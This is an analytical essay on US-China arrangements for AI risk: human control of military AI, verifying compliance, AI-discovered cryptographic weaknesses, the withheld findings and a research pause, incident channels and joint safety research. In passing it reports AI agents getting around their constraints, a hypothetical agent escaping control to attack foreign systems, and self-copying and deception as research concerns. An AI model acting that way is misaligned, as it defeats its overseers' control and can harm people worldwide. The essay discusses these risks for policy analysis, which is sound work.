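The two governments have reached two understandings about human control. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a shared position that each government included in its own account of the meeting, not a signed agreement, as Werbach calls it. It changed little for the United States, whose official policy had required human control since 2022. China's public commitment was new, and an American official had asked for it that May.

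The second understanding is broader and much less certain. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. According to China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that does not mention weapons (quoted in Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

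Bessent's words leave the scope unclear. He first referred to "any" military decision, then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. If an officer ordered a swarm of drones into an area and the drones then chose which vehicles to hit, the first version would forbid this, but the last would allow it because a person launched the operation.

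Existing policies leave similar gaps. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean different things for different weapons. In talks at the United Nations, China has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can change their behaviour by learning. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, an army could avoid it by adding an off switch.

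Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. This is believable for nuclear weapons, because a leader has strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does. But in a battle between drones, a side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to cheat or to suspect the other of cheating.

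### What verification would require

To check a rule on human control of weapons, inspectors would need to know that the software they examined was the software running in the field, and that a person really made each decision. They could not check this by counting weapons, because a drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and an engineer could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors left.

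Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a partial solution. It would work roughly like this:

1. The army keeps a sealed record of every attack, including the sensor data, the operator's commands and the times.
2. It computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents.
3. It gives the hashes to an international body soon after each attack.
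4. If another state questions an attack, the army opens that one record, and inspectors check it against the hash.

The army would not have to reveal its tactics in attacks whose records were not inspected, and it could not secretly change a record later. Random checks could then be quite effective. If 5% of the recorded attacks had no human approval and inspectors opened 50 records at random, they would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one violation. But this assumes that the army recorded every attack truthfully. An army that wanted to cheat could leave out the illegal attacks, and inspectors would need evidence from satellites, witnesses or wreckage to discover them.

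Records also cannot easily show whether the people who approved targets used their own judgment. If four officers divide 240 targets between them and must approve them all in an hour, each has one minute per target and may accept the software's output without checking it. A treaty could set a minimum time for each decision, but the side with faster software would lose the most and would probably resist the rule.

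Cyber operations and code-breaking are even harder to inspect. A mathematician or an AI model can find a flaw in a code using ordinary computers, leaving nothing for a satellite to photograph. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without learning whether the chips were being used to design medicines or break codes. To find out, they would need to see the work itself, which no intelligence agency is likely to let a rival do. Neither the 2024 statement nor Bessent's description of the 2026 understanding includes any means of checking.

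### The lattice results that Anthropic published

Events in cryptography at the end of 2026 show that a company can be open about one discovery and secretive about another. Most secure connections on the internet depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the two main systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one that large, but the American standards agency, NIST, has adopted replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The most important replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but very hard in the hundreds of dimensions that these systems use.

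Anthropic had already published AI-assisted attacks in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It said neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", or code-breaking, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic systems.

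On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, the main one being a method that a quantum computer could use to attack certain structured lattices, the type behind NIST's standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, gives the number of steps as n^O(log n) in the simplest case, where n is the size of each block of the lattice. Leaving out the constants and taking logarithms to base 2, that is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, when n is 256, and 512⁹, or 2⁸¹, when n is 512. If the number of steps grew exponentially from the same starting point, doubling n would raise it to 2¹²⁸. Larger lattices of this type therefore add less security than cryptographers had believed.

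The attack is far from practical. Its constants are so large that, by CIRG's estimate, breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks. The standards also reach higher security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

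### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, issued a statement with two other American agencies. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the faster switch. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

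On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the American government. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

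Outsiders have tried to guess the rest, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are not yet practical. Neither company has confirmed this, and the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken the methods it tells operators to remove.

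### Why openness gave way

The important difference between the lattice results and the other discoveries is what a reader could do with each. Anthropic gave the lattice results to the American government before publication too, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, and to outside cryptographers on 16 November.

Readers of the lattice papers can look for improvements to the results but cannot use them to attack anyone. Their work helps engineers decide how far to trust systems that most organisations have yet to install. The withheld findings concern systems that already protect the internet, and a reader might use those findings before the systems' owners could react. Software companies can often repair an ordinary flaw in a few weeks, but a flaw in the underlying mathematics forces every affected organisation to change to a different system. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to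 finish switching in the first half of 2027, while the deadlines for American government agencies run from 2030 to 2035. Switching will not protect old messages, because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

Publication would also bring less benefit. Outside experts could check the result, but they would mostly advise moving to post-quantum systems, which governments and companies were already recommending.

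All this would justify withholding the methods even if criminals were the only danger, and companies ordinarily keep the details of a flaw private until users have had time to fix it. Rivalry between states adds another motive. The NSA both defends American systems and attacks foreign ones, so a secret flaw may be useful to it. Suppose a government gains A by reading foreign messages while a flaw stays secret, but has a chance q of losing L because a rival finds the flaw and uses it. Secrecy is then worthwhile only when A is greater than qL. If L is three times A, for instance, q must be below one-third.

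Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that q is high. This is weaker evidence about China, because both companies are American and have some of the world's most advanced models. Still, the best public Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The American government kept the methods secret but warned the public that a problem existed. That helped Chinese defenders as well, since anyone can adopt the post-quantum standards. China's signature standard, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so Chinese organisations may have as much reason to hurry as American ones if Valsorda is right. An agency that wanted only to exploit the flaw would have said nothing. But every rival also learned from the warning that a search was likely to succeed. The warning does not settle whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had been using them. Soghoian notes that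 only people with access to classified information can answer that question.

### The reported pause in research

The American government may have gone further than asking for secrecy. On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the agency was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work and a "first look" at important findings (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). On 8 December Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) that the NSA disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause.

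Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's right to decide who sees such work. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If the same gap applies to code-breaking, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

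Soghoian's objection is a good argument against a long pause. A short pause could still help if it delayed dangerous knowledge while the most important systems switched over, but it would also delay finding other flaws that defenders need to know about. Clearances would do more lasting damage to open research. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work, and American laboratories employ many foreign experts.

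### Moonshot's restraint

The Chinese company Moonshot limited a dangerous ability in its own model, though no treaty required it to. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which is still above its predecessor's 33%.

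The filtering raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, about 83% of the 57.5-point gain it would have made without filtering. Much of the skill needed to attack software is the ability to understand it, which Moonshot's customers want. A developer can remove lessons on hacking more easily than it can remove the ability to work out an attack from general programming knowledge.

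OpenAI had faced a similar choice in September. It judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and at first limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI could keep these abilities and choose who used them because Astra is a closed model. Moonshot was about to publish its model's weights. After that, it could not choose who used the model or stop them from adding the missing material through further training.

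Moonshot's decision is evidence that competition does not always push developers to release everything they can. The company probably gave up little, since few customers choose a model for its skill at breaking into networks, and the decision may reassure foreign buyers who worry about Chinese AI. Outsiders can't check whether Moonshot kept an unfiltered version or who might be using it. An American official could welcome the safer public model and still plan for a Chinese military model without the same limits.

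## What the two governments have agreed about AI risks

Moonshot limited its own model without a treaty, but no company or country can manage every danger alone. If an AI agent built in California escapes its developer's control, it may attack computers in Chinese hospitals as easily as in American ones. Criminals can use either country's models against people in both. If one government mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack, it may retaliate against the other.

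In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for narrow cooperation, which they think could benefit the United States without requiring it to trust China, share frontier models or slow its own work. They worry most about agents that can write code, obtain passwords and use other computer systems, and they cite recent incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems got around their constraints. An attack by such an agent could spread through software that companies use worldwide, so everyone benefits if whoever notices it first warns the others.

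Whoever first notices a failure has reasons to keep quiet. Zhang and Du point out that reporting a failure makes other people safer, while the one who reports it bears the burden and may show attackers where to strike. A government that sends a warning also reveals that one of its laboratories has a system capable of causing the problem.

The Cold War offers some encouragement, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear risk while remaining enemies. Werbach notes that they worked together to prevent accidental escalation because both knew that a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating.

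A warning is useful only if the other government believes it. Suppose American officials trace a destructive cyberattack to a Chinese data centre and think a deliberate attack and an AI malfunction are equally likely. The Chinese government then reports a malfunction. If it would report one after 80% of real malfunctions, but also as a cover story after 20% of deliberate attacks, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 50% to 20% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8)). If it would report one equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 50%. Honest reports of small incidents would therefore make a warning in a serious crisis more believable. A fast warning would also be more believable, because a government that warns its target before the damage starts gives up the advantage of surprise.

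### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks when they met in California the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one.

The American government called the talks candid and constructive, but said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese government said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The main later result was Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons that November.

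Some coverage of the 2026 talks omits the earlier talks in Geneva, including Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Only the headline is wrong. In the article, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce says the September talks were the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats and security officials held the Geneva talks outside the trade negotiations, so the spokesperson's statement is consistent with them.

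The change of setting means that talks on AI no longer need a special diplomatic event, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meets his Chinese counterparts often. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. It would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to the Associated Press (published by ABC News as *Bessent* (2026)). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that China had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal. Leaving chips out avoided an argument that had taken up part of the Geneva talks, but it also excluded the subject on which China most wanted the United States to change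 its position.

Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results on the evening of the 25th in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange of views, and a channel for incidents.

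The two governments' wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it. The most visible difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where China writes "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November.

Neither text is a signed agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet a few hours after they published, but it does not change their conclusion. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the dialogue and the channel together are one of the eight items.

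### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Chinese scholars had raised the same points before the summit. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said a practical arrangement would need named departments on each side, a rule about which incidents to report, and regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo also wanted clear conditions for making contact.

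Choosing those conditions will be difficult. Important warnings may get lost among trivial ones if the governments report every malfunction, but will come too late if they report only attacks that have already caused great damage. A rule based on what a system did, such as gaining access to a foreign network without permission, would be easier to apply than one based on how serious an official thinks the incident might become.

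A channel is also useful only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart refused. In September 2026, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they had not yet settled the problem of unanswered calls either.

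### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected officials to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also thought the two countries would need to discuss new risks as the technology advanced.

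Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, for the third time that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but not in enough detail to define it.

China's account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted this, although it uses the word "agreed" for a plan to improve relations in general. The article does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel.

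The guardrails are therefore known only from American accounts, as is the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day. The leaders may well have agreed on something in conversation. But officials need to know what an agreement requires before they can carry it out, and nobody has said publicly what the guardrails are.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account |
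|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They discussed AI risks | American complaint about misuse of AI, Chinese complaint about restrictions |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, a further exchange and an incident channel | No important difference |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | American claims of agreement on guardrails and military decisions |

Trump also told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position is compatible with an agreement with China, because the American government can change or abandon an understanding between two countries more easily than rules that many countries have voted for.

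*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while their disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. The American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the day they met.

### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments' September statements refer to the "next" exchange, which implies they count that month's trade talks as the first meeting. The exchange planned for November had not happened as of 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the second meeting. It is unclear whether officials and technical experts have held a session of their own.

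The clearest result of the dialogue so far is the decision to create an incident channel. That goes further than the Geneva talks, which produced no continuing arrangement. But the governments have not shown that the channel is working or published any results from the planned comparison of testing methods.

### How each government sees the other as the obstacle

A week before the September summit, the Associated Press reported that the two governments blamed each other for the lack of progress (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, carried by ABC News, 2026). Trump argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States. American officials accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China replied that the United States wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

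In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and wrote that this would require cooperation with China. But he wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's two demands are consistent from an American point of view, since the United States can more easily accept a safer pace if its lead is secure. But China has little reason to agree, since it would be accepting limits while the chip restrictions kept it behind.

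Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University set a lower standard, telling the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that the leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also called for more dialogue. The September statements met Sacks's standard because both governments endorsed a discussion of AI's risks.

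### The warning in Qiushi

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

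Party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas the leadership considers acceptable, so a Chinese regulator who wants to delay a dangerous model can now cite the essay. The essay also weakens the American argument that China would never take the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

However, the essay is not a policy and does not commit any laboratory to slow down. The Party also has a diplomatic reason to publish it, because a warning about global dangers supports China's case for new international institutions. Tests that Chinese companies had to pass before releasing their most capable models would be better evidence of what the government believes, especially if some models failed.

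### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional proposal is a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, and China suggested Shanghai for the headquarters. Xi promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that autumn.

The American government has opposed global governance of AI. The Action Plan directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li that was a runner-up in a 2026 contest. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of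 AI. Trump repeated that position in Shenzhen.

The proposal can be read as China's offer to start a common institution that the world needs. Many countries have too few AI researchers and too little computing power to test a powerful model themselves. Li argues that no mature international body assesses AI risks the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate science. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but it is still new. Zhou Bo says that China's international work on AI focuses on what developing countries need, such as open models, infrastructure and training, and is also open to rich countries.

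Others read the proposal as a bid for influence. The host of a new organisation can shape its staff, agenda and early rules. If the organisation also trains officials on Chinese models and helps their governments buy Chinese equipment, it will create customers for Chinese companies.

Both readings can be correct. The United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, which is based in Washington and lends to countries in financial trouble. Major decisions there need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%, so it can block them alone. The fund is useful to its members and also gives the American government unusual power. Voting rules would therefore be better evidence about China's proposal than speeches are. An organisation in which China could not control appointments or block decisions would be much closer to a common institution. If the United States stayed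 out, it would lose its best chance to bargain over those rules.

### Joint research on safety and governance

Scholars from the two countries kept meeting when their governments did not. Li claims that cooperation on governance research "intensified" after Trump returned to office in January 2025, while policy cooperation broke down.

The political part of the claim was largely right when Li wrote. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and in June it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Li doubted that any bilateral framework would emerge under this administration, but the September announcement has since made that prediction outdated.

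Li describes several substantial research projects, including a dialogue on AI and security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds. The two institutions have published a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. The glossary helps prevent simple misunderstandings, such as two officials using "autonomous" for different kinds of weapon.

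The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval. Their Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Earlier in 2025, Singapore hosted a conference that produced a list of AI safety research priorities, which had 88 signatories from 11 countries.

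These examples are good evidence that cooperation survived, but they only weakly support the claim that it grew. Li does not compare the number of joint projects or papers before and after January 2025. Three of the five International Dialogues in the essay took place in the year from October 2023, before Trump's return, and only two in the longer period after it. The Brookings dialogue and the first edition of the glossary also predate his return. Some of the work is better described as discussion than research, since a statement of red lines reports what its signatories believe and does not test anything.

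Li's explanation of why the work survived is more convincing. Private foundations paid for the Brookings dialogue, so neither government could end it by cutting a budget. Cooperation on climate policy, by contrast, depended on presidents and their envoys, and shrank when Trump withdrew support during his first term. But the same independence limits the scholars' influence. Li reports that American participants in these talks have little contact with the experts who brief Congress, and that there is no mechanism for adding the glossary's definitions to American technical standards.

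Chinese participants are often closer to their government. A Chinese research network on AI safety, launched in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties. These ties give the network's members a better chance of being heard in Beijing, but foreign partners may wonder whether the members are speaking freely. Li suggests that Washington treat the talks as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking, which would give even suspicious officials a reason to support them.

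### Whether safety knowledge helps a rival

Sharing safety knowledge can also help a competitor build better models. Suppose a Chinese company spends three months checking each new model, while an American company that is four months ahead needs one month because it has a better method. If the American company shares the method, the Chinese company saves two months and halves the gap.

Whether sharing is worthwhile for the United States depends on how severe the danger is. If better checks reduced the chance of a Chinese AI accident that harms Americans from 2% to 1%, sharing would be worthwhile when the harm was more than 100 times as bad as losing two months of the lead. An ordinary software failure would rarely be that bad, but an engineered pandemic could easily be. People who expect only ordinary failures will therefore tend to oppose sharing and those who fear catastrophes to favour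 it, even if they agree about how much China would gain.

The risk also varies with what the two countries share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* judges each kind of research by whether it would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds that shared safety procedures and methods for verifying agreements are promising areas for cooperation. Incident warnings are also fairly safe to share, because a warning such as "one of our agents has entered your banking network" reveals that a system exists but not how to build it.

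The comparison of testing methods that Bessent expects is riskier. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has to contain questions about making pathogens. A developer could train a model on those questions to make it more dangerous, or use the scores to choose the most capable of several versions. Officials could avoid much of this risk by keeping the questions secret and comparing only how they run the tests, such as how long experts spend trying to misuse a model and what result would stop its release.
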